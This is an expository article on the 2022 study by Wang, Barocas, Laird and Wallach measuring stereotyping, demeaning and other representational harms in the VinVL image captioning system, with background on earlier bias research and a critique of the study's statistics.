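# Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning: The 2022 Study by Wang, Barocas, Laird and Wallach

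## Before 2022: from "bias" in captions to named harms

Image captioning is the task of generating one sentence that describes the most salient things in an image. Its most commonly stated use is to describe pictures to blind and low-vision people. Many of those pictures show people, and an automatic caption can misdescribe them in ways that involve their gender, race or standing. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) proposed several techniques for measuring each of five kinds of harm and tried them on one leading captioning system. Angelina Wang was a researcher at Princeton University and a former intern at Microsoft Research; Solon Barocas, Kristen Laird and Hanna Wallach worked at Microsoft. The study's aim was to develop the measures and learn what makes such harms hard to measure, rather than to audit the system.

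### How a captioning system worked

Captioning systems of about 2021 combined two models. A computer vision model turned the image into visual features (numbers that encode what the picture contains) and, in some systems, word labels. A language model then generated the caption one word at a time, each depending on all the words before it. Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a kitchen with a caption that mentions wooden cabinets and black appliances but nothing else in the room.

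Developers trained most captioning systems to give a high probability to captions written by people. A common source was COCO (Common Objects in Context), a set of 123,287 photographs from Flickr, each with five captions by paid crowdworkers. This training favours stock phrasing, so many different pictures get the same caption, such as "A person playing tennis." Researchers score a system by comparing its captions with the human ones. Two common metrics, BLEU and CIDEr, count matching runs of words. Another, SPICE, compares scene graphs, which represent the objects in each caption, their attributes and the relationships between them.

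Researchers had already studied fairness in a related task, image tagging, in which a system attaches separate words to a picture. Captioning differs from tagging in three ways. First, a caption covers only what is most salient, which is subjective. A vision model might, for example, treat a football as salient only when a masculine-presenting person is next to it. Second, a sentence ties its adjectives and verbs to particular people, so a system can attach some of them to one social group more than to another. Third, a tagger chooses from a fixed list that its makers can inspect, but a captioning system can generate any word, which makes its failures hard to foresee. The first difference is not sharp, since *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also describes tagging as a matter of salience.

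### What earlier studies had measured

Some of the bias in captioning systems comes from the people who write the training captions. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examined a collection of over 30,000 images with five crowdsourced descriptions each. The dataset's creators had assumed that the descriptions contained only what the image showed. In one photograph, a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms look at each other. One crowdworker wrote roughly that, but another wrote "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture." Van Miltenburg sorted such descriptions into two classes. Linguistic bias is a systematic difference in word choice between social categories, as in "female surgeon". Unwarranted inferences are guesses that go beyond the visible evidence, and he identified six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and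 status or occupation.

This taxonomy had no automated measure, and van Miltenburg thought one would be difficult to find because language is so rich. One hand count covered pictures whose descriptions contained the word "baby", of which 504 showed white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies. Describers mentioned that the baby was white in less than 1% of the pictures of white babies. They mentioned race much more often for the other two groups, though the evidence for that comes from only seven pictures.

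Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, studied how captioning systems choose between "man" and "woman". Their baseline system used the wrong gender word for 34.1% of the images of women and 4.2% of the images of men. It also exaggerated patterns in the data. Among captions that mentioned both a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans referred to a man, compared with 81% of the baseline's. To see what drove the choice of word, the researchers blanked out one patch of the image at a time and recorded how far the probability of "man" or "woman" dropped. The most influential patch lay on the person in only 42.8% of cases, and in the rest the system was drawing on the surroundings.

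Their remedy, a model named Equalizer, added two penalties to the training. The first applied to images with the person masked out and grew with the gap between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". The second applied to images with the person visible and grew as the wrong gender word became more probable relative to the right one, but it still allowed the system to write "person". The error rate for women fell to 13.0%, while the rate for men stayed about level at 4.6%. However, the share of men whom the system correctly called men fell from 75.1% to 59.0%, because it wrote neutral words more often.

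Race had received less attention. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) paid crowdworkers to record the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO images, with three workers labelling each person. Zhao and colleagues used skin colour as a proxy for race, dividing a six-point medical scale into lighter and darker halves. Lighter-skinned people were 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people, and only 226 images were categorised as showing darker-skinned women. Wang and colleagues reused these annotations in 2022. The annotations also cast doubt on the older gender figures. Burns and colleagues had taken an image's gender label from its human captions. When Zhao and colleagues checked 5,413 labels made by that rule, they judged that 32.3% of the images could not reliably be given a single gender label,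 for instance because the person was too small.

Zhao and colleagues then ran six captioning systems on the annotated images. Four of the six scored 1.9 to 3.2 CIDEr points higher on images of lighter-skinned people, a small gap for systems that scored above 90. SPICE scores showed no noticeable gap. But images of lighter- and darker-skinned people also differ in their scenery, so they built a set of 876 images, paired so that the scenes were as alike as possible. In this set, the human captions of lighter-skinned people were slightly more positive in tone, and the systems did not widen that difference.

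Word choice, however, did differ between the groups. The team trained a simple classifier to predict which group an image showed from the common words in its caption. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 61.8 on the human captions and between 62.8 and 68.0 on those from the six systems. Zhao and colleagues concluded that more advanced systems tend to describe the groups more differently. Their figures support this only weakly, since the classifier scored 65.9 on one of the older systems and 64.4 on one of the newer ones, with overlapping margins of error.

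One of the differences behind these scores was that "road" was associated with darker-skinned people and "street" with lighter-skinned people, which the researchers themselves called relatively innocuous. Wang and colleagues criticized the earlier work, some of it Wang's own, for uncovering a variety of differences without saying which harms they might cause.

### From "bias" to harm

The complaint was older in research on language systems. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on "bias" in such systems and found that the word covered quite different things. "Racial bias" could refer to how text portrays people, as when a model placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. It could also refer to how a system treats the people who write, as when a filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive.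 Of the papers, 16% gave only vague motives or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical motive. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research had pointed out in a 2017 keynote, reported by Gizmodo (2017), that "bias" also has an established technical meaning, usually errors in estimation or sampling.

Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They categorised harms using a distinction from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Wallach. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs or credit, from members of a group. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others, which affects what people believe and feel about them. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men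 is a standard example.

Many of the papers surveyed by Blodgett and colleagues treated representational harms only as a step towards allocative ones. For example, stereotypes in a language model might one day distort the screening of job applicants. Yet while 30 papers named allocative harm as a motive, only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues argued that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place. This view suits captioning, since people form impressions from captions even though a caption seldom decides who gets a loan.

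"Representational harm" is still a broad heading. Wang and colleagues divided it into five types, which they took from a 2021 workshop paper on image tagging by Jared Katzman, Barocas, Wallach and others (the 2023 version sets the first type apart from the rest):

- Denying self-identification: imposing identity categories on people without their consent or knowledge. A caption that begins "A woman" does this if the person pictured does not identify as one.
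- Reifying social groups: presenting the link between appearance and group membership as natural and fixed. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, give the example of a description that reads only "person" and "red nail polish". A reader may take the polish as proof of gender, and the supposed link grows stronger.
- Stereotyping: reproducing oversimplified beliefs about a social group that support a harmful social hierarchy, as when a caption mentions a gun that is not in the picture and the person pictured is Black.
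- Erasing: failing to recognise people, attributes or artifacts associated with a social group. Katzman and colleagues describe a picture of women suffragists on the march for which a system offers only "people", "walking" and "street", and a caption could fail in the same way.
- Demeaning: casting a social group as lower in status or less deserving of respect, as when a caption calls a Black man a "boy".

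The types overlap. Wang and colleagues count the wrongly mentioned gun as demeaning as well as stereotyping.

### Why the harms can be measured only indirectly

Stereotyping is what social scientists call a construct, an abstract thing that researchers must infer because they can't observe it directly the way they can observe a person's height. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to the study of computer systems. One of its examples is socioeconomic status, which a researcher might measure by income. That choice of a concrete procedure is called an operationalization. It rests on the assumption that income tracks status, which fails for an artist with a low income and a large fortune.

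Such a gap can cause harm. Some American health systems wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs in programmes that offered extra help, and they operationalized need as cost. But Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients with comparable needs, so their past care had cost less. In one model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The model could predict cost accurately, but it lacked validity as a measure of need. Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the construct it is meant to reflect. Reliability is whether similar inputs give similar results, and a reliable measure can still be wrong every time.

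Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which researchers have to argue for with several kinds of evidence. Researchers also have to state which meaning of a contested construct they have in mind, because two measures that disagree may be measuring different things. Validity is hard to establish for captions because researchers can observe a wrong word but not whether a stereotype caused it. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed more than one measure for each type of harm, hoping that together they would cover more of the construct than any could alone.

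### Whose harm

A caption can harm the people in the picture or the people who read or hear the caption. Wang and colleagues considered only the people in the picture, although researchers usually justify work on captioning by its benefit to the people who use the captions. They had doubts about that justification because captions in the standard datasets contain no proper names and often include phrases like "picture of". Both practices go against the quality standards for alt text, the written description that a blind person's screen reader speaks aloud.

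The interests of blind readers and the people pictured can conflict, as Hanley and colleagues showed in their account of Facebook, which began generating alt text automatically in 2016. Its staff listed 200 common concepts from a sample of photos, then removed 103 of them. These included all gender words, because the staff considered gender more complex and personal than what a photo shows. The system had to be about 80% confident before it output a concept, and up to 98% for a few sensitive ones. Blind participants in the company's studies had asked for more detail about people, but Facebook held back for fear that wrong or offensive tags could hurt the people pictured and embarrass blind readers, who could not check them. The resulting descriptions left out a great deal. For a photograph of President Kennedy in his car moments before his assassination, the system produced "Ten people, car."

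The Cooper Hewitt museum in New York, whose staff write alt text by hand, started from the opposite principle, that anything a sighted person can see should be shared with those who cannot. In 2021, its guidelines called for describing skin tone where clearly visible and gender where "clearly performed and/or verifiable". Museums have time to check, while Facebook had 350 million new images a day, but Hanley and colleagues did not think that scale or accuracy explained the whole difference. Even if a system recognised wheelchairs almost perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether a given picture calls for mentioning one.

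One compromise is to describe appearance and leave identity to the reader. Hanley and colleagues cite an interview study by Cynthia Bennett and others with 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so had an interest both in getting useful descriptions and in how they were described themselves. All but one thought that automatic descriptions would be more respectful if they kept to appearance. Someone still has to choose which details to include, however. A sighted person infers identity from many subtle cues, but a blind reader has only the two or three crude ones the system supplies, so a detail such as nail polish influences the reader's guess more than it should.

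## 2022: the design of the study and its measures of stereotyping

### The pictures and the system

Wang and colleagues tested their measures on two sets of captioned pictures. They took 17,360 from COCO, the part of its 2014 validation set that also appears in Visual Genome, a database of pictures in which crowdworkers labelled objects, attributes and relationships. Another 14,560 came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images from the web. Each image in that collection has one caption, adapted from the alt text on the original page. A cleaning program discarded pornographic or profane text and replaced people's names with general terms such as "actor". Nobody enforces standards for alt text, so the quality varies widely, and one caption reads "make a recipe that will please the whole family with this recipe!"

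The captioning system was VinVL, which led several public rankings at the time and had outperformed all 263 models on the COCO captioning leaderboard. *VinVL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a vision model that recognises 1,848 kinds of object and 524 attributes, joined to a language model trained on 8.85 million combinations of text and image. The training data included captions from COCO and Conceptual Captions, so the study tested VinVL on kinds of picture similar to those it was trained on.

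### Four stages

Wang and colleagues worked with four descriptions of each picture, which they called stages:

1. Labels by people, which list what the picture contains.
2. Labels from VinVL's vision model.
3. Captions by people.
4. Captions from VinVL.

They had no human labels for Conceptual Captions, so only COCO had all four.

Some harms, such as an insulting word, are visible in a caption on its own. Others become visible only when a researcher compares two stages and treats one as "ground truth". The choice of comparison also narrows down where a harm arose. In an invented example, VinVL's caption for a picture of a woman mentions an oven that isn't there. If the human labels list no oven, the word is an error, but it could come from the human captions or from any part of the system. If the vision model's labels list no oven either, the error came from the human captions or the language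 model. If the human captions do not mention an oven, Wang and colleagues rule those captions out and attribute the error to the system as a whole.

The last two inferences are less secure than the first. VinVL's language model receives visual features as well as labels. Wang and colleagues assumed that the two carry the same information, but the features could contain information about something oven-like that no label identifies. The system also learned from the captions of many pictures, and a pattern in those captions could lead it to mention an oven here, even though the people who captioned this picture never did.

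### From sentences to comparable units

Captions are sentences rather than lists of labels, so Wang and colleagues first converted each caption into a scene graph. They followed the method of the SPICE metric (*SPICE*, 2016), which uses a parser with nine linguistic rules to build such graphs from sentences. For each COCO image, they merged the graphs of the five human captions into one. Scene graphs leave out fluency and dialect, which the researchers accepted because they considered meaning more relevant to these harms than syntax. SPICE's graphs also combine objects of the same class. A caption about a young woman and an old woman would produce a single "woman" with both attributes, which is a drawback in a study of which adjectives are applied to which people.

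Wang and colleagues next replaced each word with a synset, a group of words that share one meaning in the dictionary database WordNet. "Big" and "large" share a synset for size, but "big" also belongs to 17 others. They chose each word's most common synset with the right part of speech: nouns for objects, adjectives for attributes, and verbs or prepositions for relationships. This goes wrong for "controller", whose most common synset means an accountant, so a caption about a child with a video game controller would seem to mention an accountant.

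Wang and colleagues report that the rule works for most words. *A Novel Word Sense Disambiguation Approach Using WordNet Knowledge Graph* (2021) reports accuracies between 55.2% and 67.8% for similar rules on standard tests. The rule is probably more accurate on captions because their vocabulary is plain, but the comparison suggests that "controller" is not a rare exception.

### What the measures take for granted

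Several measures depend on word lists, for instance to decide whether a caption mentions a social group. The lists have to contain every relevant word and no irrelevant ones, but language about identity keeps changing. WordNet lacks words such as "non-binary" and "genderqueer".

The measures also depend on good "ground truth". The Visual Genome database kept an attribute or relationship if at least two of three workers judged it correct, according to *Visual Genome* (2016). Objects went through a faster check. These checks remove wrong labels but don't add missing ones. Zhang and colleagues, who trained VinVL's vision model partly on this database, called its annotations noisy and incomplete. *DeiSAM* (2024) also reports incomplete and wrong entries, found by inspecting examples by hand. Human captions pose a more basic difficulty because there is no single correct way to caption a picture,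 and two careful people can disagree about whether someone in it is worth mentioning.

The gender and skin tone labels came from crowdworkers employed by Zhao and colleagues, and each picture took the label of the largest person in it. Of the labelled pictures, 47.4% were labelled male and 21.0% female, while 64.6% were labelled lighter-skinned and 7.0% darker-skinned. The rest were mixed or unclear. For gender, the workers could choose only male, female or "unsure". They disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces, and people whose looks depart from gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Only 2.2% of people lacked an agreed gender label because of these disagreements, but some of them are people whose captions a study of stereotyping would want to examine.

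Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the labels may not match how the people pictured would describe themselves. They wrote that they may have erased or mislabelled some people by using these labels, which is itself a harm.

### Words that do not belong in the caption

The researchers devised four measures of stereotyping. They put two in a supplement because others had already used similar techniques. These compare how often objects, attributes and relationships occur for different groups, and how the pattern changes between stages.

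One of the two measures in the main text looks for words that a caption wrongly includes, on the hypothesis that a stereotype may have supplied them. It covers three scenarios:

- The word names something that no picture can show. Wang and colleagues used lists of such nouns and adjectives, including those for occupation, mood, ethnicity and attractiveness. For verbs they used a list of visible actions and counted almost everything outside it. "Lay down" is on the list and "relax" is not.
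- The word is too specific. If the human labels list only "fruit" and the caption mentions an apple, the system has added a detail that the labellers may not have been able to see. WordNet's hierarchy, in which a fork is a kind of utensil, identifies these cases.
- The word names something visible that is not in the picture, which researchers call a hallucination.

Of the 17,360 COCO captions, 11,328 (65%) included at least one word that was hallucinated (68% of the cases), referred to something no picture can show (23%), or was overly specific (9%). For Conceptual Captions, the figure was 11,539 of 14,560 (79%).

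Wang and colleagues called both percentages overinclusive upper bounds, so neither is a rate of stereotyping. If a caption mentions an object that the labellers overlooked, the object counts as a hallucination. WordNet treats "street" as a kind of "road" and "couple" as a kind of "group", so ordinary synonyms count as excessive detail. The bound for Conceptual Captions is even looser, because the only "ground truth" for each image is one caption adapted from alt text. If the alt text mentions only a dog and VinVL mentions a dog on grass, the grass counts against VinVL.

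A separate test of the same system gives some idea of the excess. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested several versions of VinVL on COCO test pictures and found a hallucinated object in 10.0% to 10.9% of the captions. They counted only COCO's 80 object types, which are well labelled, and accepted synonyms such as "puppy" for "dog". If each case in Wang and colleagues' study is one caption, hallucinations affected about 44% of its COCO captions, roughly four times the rate. Part of the gap arises because that study also counted attributes and relationships, and part presumably comes from missing labels. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

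Dai and colleagues also show that a hallucination may have little to do with social groups. Shown a green rubbish bin with a face on it, a version of VinVL described "a picture of a dog". The hallucination rate for two versions of the system rose to 21.2% and 32.1% on pictures of objects outside COCO's categories, so tests on COCO understate how often VinVL hallucinates elsewhere.

The figure for Conceptual Captions is too high in one respect, but it also leaves out some cases, so it isn't a strict upper bound. As Wang and colleagues point out, the measure misses a hallucination that appears in both the human caption and VinVL's caption for the same web image. The comparison therefore can't reveal a stereotype that people and the system share.

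### Which errors to look at first

Deciding whether a stereotype explains an error takes historical and contextual knowledge, so a person has to read the cases. With more than 11,000 of them, Wang and colleagues needed a way to choose. They kept a word only if its synset was sufficiently associated with some social group, using the quantity

max over groups of [P(group, synset) − P(group) · P(synset)].

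The researchers compared how often a group and a synset occurred together with how often they would if they were unrelated. They kept words for which the first figure exceeded the second by more than 0.005, a threshold that users can adjust. They then ranked these words by false positive rate, so that repeated errors came before isolated ones.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 30% of the pictures show women and the rest show men.

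| Word | P(synset) | P(women, synset) | Expected if unrelated | Difference | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baby | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.012 | yes |
| apple | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.001 | no |
| apron | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0012 | 0.0028 | no |

"Baby" passes because it occurs with women twice as often as expected, and "apple" fails because it is almost unrelated to gender. But "apron" also fails, even though every apron in the example occurs with a woman, because the difference depends on how common the word is. A word cannot occur with a group more often than it occurs at all, so the difference is always smaller than P(synset), and a word in under 0.5% of cases can never pass. If the probabilities refer to the 17,360 COCO captions, this excludes every word that appears in 86 captions or fewer.

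The threshold is also stricter for small groups. Given the proportions of the two groups in the labelled pictures, a word that appears in 4% of captions overall would meet the threshold for darker-skinned people only if it appeared in more than 11% of their captions, while just under 5% would be enough for lighter-skinned people. The researchers' example of a racial stereotype is a gun wrongly mentioned in the caption of a Black person, which is likely to be a rare error about a group that COCO seldom shows. A lower threshold would help detect such errors, as would dividing the two terms instead of subtracting them, though a ratio would also favour words that appeared with a group once or twice by accident.

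Wang and colleagues show several highly ranked hallucinations that they think are probably due to stereotypes. They do not report in the main text how many of the 11,328 captions passed the filter, or how many of those a human reader judged to be stereotyping. The measure therefore identified possible cases of stereotyping but did not estimate how common it was.

### Objects that captions mention for one group and not another

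Because captions describe only part of an image, they can also stereotype without containing any error, by mentioning an object when one kind of person has it and omitting it when another does. To study this, Wang and colleagues adapted a method from Berg and colleagues' *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (2012), which modelled what people choose to describe in a picture using factors that include size and location. If captions still mention objects at different rates for two groups after a model accounts for the objects' size and location, a stereotype may be the reason.

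The analysis required gender and skin tone labels, so it covered only COCO. It examined each of the 500 most common object types separately. To analyze ties, for example, the researchers selected the pictures that contained a tie and a person with a gender label, and recorded whether VinVL's caption mentioned the tie. They then made 1,000 random splits of these pictures, each with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They kept an object type in the analysis if more than 900 of the training sets contained both captions that mentioned the object and captions that did not.

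For each usable split, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of features. Of its 1,001 features, 1,000 represented the sizes and locations of all 500 object types, and one represented the group of the largest person. The coefficient of the group feature measures how the likelihood of a mention changes with the group when the layout stays the same. They derived a 95% confidence interval for this coefficient from the set of models and kept the object types whose interval excluded zero, which left 23 for gender and 20 for skin tone.

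In Wang and colleagues' two examples, VinVL correctly mentioned dresses less often when the largest person was labelled male, and ties less often when that person was labelled female. The tie result is more persuasive because, in the pictures they print, the captions omit ties worn by women in the foreground but mention ties worn by men in the foreground. In a later survey, reported in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), most respondents linked 13 of COCO's 80 object types to one gender, and ties were among them. In the dress pictures, the man is in the foreground and someone behind him wears the dress, so the researchers concede that the omission is "perhaps" justified. The controls for size and location should have dealt with background dresses, so if such pictures explain the result, the controls were too crude.

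### How much the 23 and 20 differences prove

Even if gender made no difference to any object type, a test at the 95% level would give a false alarm one time in twenty, so 500 tests would flag about 25 object types by chance. The study flagged 23 and 20. However, some of the 500 types will have failed the condition on splits, and Wang and colleagues do not state in the main text how many they tested. Chance would account for only about five of the 23 if they tested 100 types, but could account for nearly all of them if they tested 450. The main text also does not mention a correction for the number of tests.

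The intervals are probably too narrow. Any two of the 1,000 training sets share about 70% of their pictures, so the models' results are far from independent. How much this matters depends on how the researchers calculated the intervals, which they do not specify in the main text.

One common method is to take the average coefficient and its standard error. Adding more splits shrinks that error even though the splits contain no new information. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) describes this problem for repeated splits in general. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits in which a standard correction for overlap raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091, above the usual 0.05 threshold. For 1,000 splits of 70% and 30%, the same correction would make an interval about 21 times wider. The correction was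 designed for comparing the performance of two algorithms, so it is only a rough guide for a coefficient.

The other obvious method uses the spread of the 1,000 coefficients. This spread does not shrink as splits are added, but it still understates the uncertainty because the training sets resemble each other more than fresh samples would. A formula in *The Jackknife Estimation Method* (2016) multiplies the variance by the ratio of pictures kept to pictures left out. That ratio is 7/3 here, so the interval becomes about one and a half times as wide. Without this adjustment, a nominal 95% interval would behave like an 80% one, and about one test in five would give a false alarm. The study seems more likely to have used this method than the first, whose intervals would be 21 times too narrow and would have flagged almost every object type.

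The small number of pictures is another weakness. Zhao and colleagues labelled 15,762 of the 40,504 pictures in COCO's validation set. If those were spread evenly, about 4,600 of the pictures in the 2022 study had a single gender label. An object would have to appear in nearly a third of these for its training sets to contain more pictures than the model had features, and few objects are that common. With fewer pictures than features, an ordinary logistic regression has no unique solution. Researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, but the result for gender then depends partly on the penalty's strength. Wang and colleagues do not describe a penalty in the main text.

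A permutation test could address the first two problems together. It would shuffle the gender labels among the pictures, repeat the whole procedure, and count how many object types it flagged with random labels. If only 4 of 999 shuffles flagged 23 or more object types, the p-value would be 5/1,000, and chance would be a poor explanation for the total. The test would not show which of the 23 differences were real, or whether a stereotype explained any of them.

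## 2022: the measures of demeaning and what the authors concluded

A caption can demean people by using one insulting word or by failing to mention them. Wang and colleagues devised four measures of demeaning and applied all four to VinVL's captions and most of them to the human captions.

### Demeaning words

Nobody can check every word a captioning system might generate, so the researchers used two lists. The nouns came from *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), a study of the image database ImageNet for which graduate students had marked WordNet's synsets for kinds of people as safe or unsafe. The adjectives came from *Talking about other people* (2018), in which van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen sorted adjectives that describe people into categories. Wang and colleagues used the "judgment" category.

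Many words have several meanings, of which only one may be demeaning. The researchers therefore counted captions in three ways:

- Lower bound: all of a word's synsets are on a list.
- Estimate: the word's most common synset is on a list.
- Upper bound: at least one of the word's synsets is on a list.

A caption about cows in a field would count toward the upper bound if the list includes "cow" as an insult for a woman, but not toward the estimate.

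| Captions | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, by VinVL | 0 | 0 | 977 |
| COCO, by people | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| Conceptual Captions, by VinVL | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| Conceptual Captions, by people | 11 | 37 | 662 |

The paper prints "COCO" for the last row as well, but the context shows that it means Conceptual Captions.

Wang and colleagues concluded that VinVL used fewer demeaning words than people did on both datasets. The evidence for Conceptual Captions is weak. If VinVL and the human writers were equally likely to use such words, a gap as large as the one observed (28 for VinVL and 37 for people) would still arise by chance about one time in three, assuming that few images had a listed word in both captions.

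The words that the measure found are also milder than its name suggests. In the three captions that Wang and colleagues print as examples, they are "villager", "homeless" and "clown". "Clown" is presumably on the list because it can also mean a fool, but it seems to be a plain description in the caption "portrait of a crazy clown holding a blank sign isolated on white". The researchers do not highlight "crazy", which is arguably ruder.

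The lists can miss words too. Zhao and colleagues searched COCO's training captions for a list of profane words and found matches, including racial slurs and homophobic and sexist language, in 0.40% of the sentences. At that rate, the five human captions for each of the 17,360 COCO pictures would contain about 350 such sentences, six times the estimate of 58. Profane and demeaning words are not the same, but they overlap enough to suggest that the choice of list matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues also found rare instances of offensive language in captions from Oscar, the system VinVL was based on, so VinVL's zero on COCO may depend on the list.

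### People whom captions leave out

Wang and colleagues regarded the failure to mention a person as demeaning because it is a form of dehumanization. They took this idea from psychology and from *Person, Human, Neither*, a study of image tagging by Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues. Omissions harm a group in particular if they happen to that group more often, so the measure compares how often they happen across groups.

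The comparison covers only COCO, which has the necessary labels. The researchers kept the pictures in which people filled more than 10% of the frame, to exclude passers-by not worth mentioning. They then calculated how often the generated captions mentioned nobody, and did the same for the vision model's labels and the human captions. The main text gives figures only for skin tone, where a positive difference apparently means that darker-skinned people went unmentioned more often.

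| Description of the picture | Difference, darker and lighter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| VinVL's captions | .0113 ± .0157 | −.0044 to .0270 |
| Vision model's labels | .0022 ± .0067 | −.0045 to .0089 |
| Human captions | .0003 ± .0069 | −.0066 to .0072 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues noted that the difference was smallest for the human captions and largest for VinVL's, and suggested that the system as a whole may be amplifying the harm.

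The published figures don't support this suggestion, which depends on the gap of .0110 between .0113 and .0003. That gap has its own margin of error. Because both figures come from the same pictures, the margin narrows to the extent that VinVL and the human writers left people out of the same ones. But even if VinVL missed everyone the human writers missed, the margin would be about ±.014, so the gap could be zero.

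The 2022 study also had few pictures of darker-skinned people, about 470 if the labelled pictures were spread evenly, and fewer after the 10% rule. A difference of .0113 therefore amounts to five pictures at most. The researchers would have needed roughly four times as many pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

The comparison also favours the human captions. The study merged the five human captions for each picture, so a person counts as unmentioned only if all five writers left them out. If each writer independently omitted people from 6% of the pictures of one group and 5% of the other, all five would omit the person in fewer than one picture in a million for either group, and the difference between the groups would be negligible. Real writers agree more often than that, but merging still shrinks the difference between groups in the human captions.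 Scoring each human caption separately would remove the problem.

For Conceptual Captions, which has no labels, the researchers looked for images where the human caption mentioned a person and VinVL's did not. Some were real omissions. A person had written "father and son on a horse", and VinVL wrote "horse and cart on the road". Others showed the measure failing:

- One human caption read "with spring comes a pop of color!" The most common synset of "pop" means a father, so the caption appeared to mention a person.
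- Another human caption referred to the person who had posted the image, who was not in it.
- A third described an abstract painting as a man playing guitar, and VinVL described it as pink wallpaper. Wang and colleagues accept that such a painting allows many reasonable interpretations.

They do not report how many cases of each kind they found. This version of the measure also does not account for social groups, so it can show that a system overlooks people but not that it overlooks some groups more than others.

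### Harms already known from elsewhere

Some words are demeaning only when they refer to certain people. "Boy" is harmless when it refers to a child, but it has long been used to insult Black men. No general word list can capture this, so Wang and colleagues chose four harms known from earlier research or real incidents: calling Black men "boys", calling women "girls", wrongly mentioning a weapon when the person pictured is Black, and calling Black people animals. The last is based on a 2015 incident, also cited by Barlas and colleagues, in which Google Photos tagged pictures of two Black people as "gorillas".

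The researchers found one or more of the four harms in 27 of VinVL's COCO captions, 45 of its captions for Conceptual Captions, and 178 of the human COCO captions. They give no human figure for Conceptual Captions, where the human captions served as "ground truth". They don't break the totals down by harm, but they say that calling women "girls" was the most common of the four on both datasets. They add that this may be because the datasets contain far fewer pictures of Black people than of women.

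The study has so few pictures of darker-skinned people that the totals provide almost no information about the three racial harms. Men make up 65.1% of those pictures according to the labels of Zhao and colleagues, which would give the study about 300 pictures of darker-skinned men. A system that called such men "boys" once in every 1,000 pictures would have about a three in four chance of never doing so in this sample. The same rate would affect a great many people on a service as large as Google Photos.

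In Conceptual Captions, the human caption is the only evidence of who is in the image, so a racial harm can be detected only if that caption mentions race. In COCO's training captions, Zhao and colleagues found racial descriptors for only 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. If web captions are similar, nearly all of the 45 cases must be women called "girls". Some of those may be disagreements about age, since one writer can reasonably call a teenager a "woman" and another a "girl".

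### "Female" as a noun

Wang and colleagues consider it demeaning to refer to a person with an adjective used as a noun, as in "the female walked in the room", because this reduces the person to one aspect of their identity, such as their reproductive ability. Many identity adjectives can be misused this way, but the researchers counted only "female". They found these uses with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, an adjective and so on.

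VinVL used "female" as a noun in none of its COCO captions, while people did so in 33. For Conceptual Captions, VinVL did so in two captions and people in nine. One human caption uses "female" for the woman but "man" for the man: "happy couple enjoying flying on the street, female on the man's back".

This is the most direct of the four measures, since it needs no demographic labels or "ground truth", but it still produced an error. The researchers print two captions by VinVL, presumably the two they counted. One describes runners "greeting male and female at the start of a marathon", which is a real case, though it treats men the same way. The other begins "happy female high school student", where the tagger mistook the adjective "female" for a noun. That would leave one real case in 14,560 captions.

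### Why the system often scored better than people

Wang and colleagues attribute VinVL's low counts to the stock phrasing its training favours. If four out of five people write "woman" and the fifth writes "female", a system does best by always writing "woman", so rare words, including rare insults, drop out. Repetitive wording was an old problem in captioning. *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016) cites a 2015 system that produced unique descriptions only 47.0% of the time.

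Rarity may not be the only reason a word is missing from generated captions. In COCO's training captions, Zhao and colleagues counted "Japanese" 69 times, "uncooked" 88 times and "soaked" 61 times. The captioning system AoANet used "uncooked" twice and "soaked" six times but never "Japanese". Zhao and colleagues concluded that rarity does not fully explain why racial descriptors disappear. The counts are too small to prove much, and nobody has shown that the same holds for demeaning words.

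If the explanation is right, a low count is due more to bland wording than to respect for the people pictured, and a system that wrote more varied captions could score worse.

The number of captions also distorts the comparison. Each COCO picture had five human captions and only one from VinVL, so people had more chances to use a demeaning word. It is unclear from the paper whether the human totals count captions or pictures. If they count captions, dividing the human total by five gives a fair comparison. If they count pictures, the fair figure is between a fifth of the total and the whole total, depending on how often several writers used such a word for the same picture.

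| COCO measure | VinVL | People, as published | People, for one caption per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning words, estimate | 0 | 58 | 12 to 58 |
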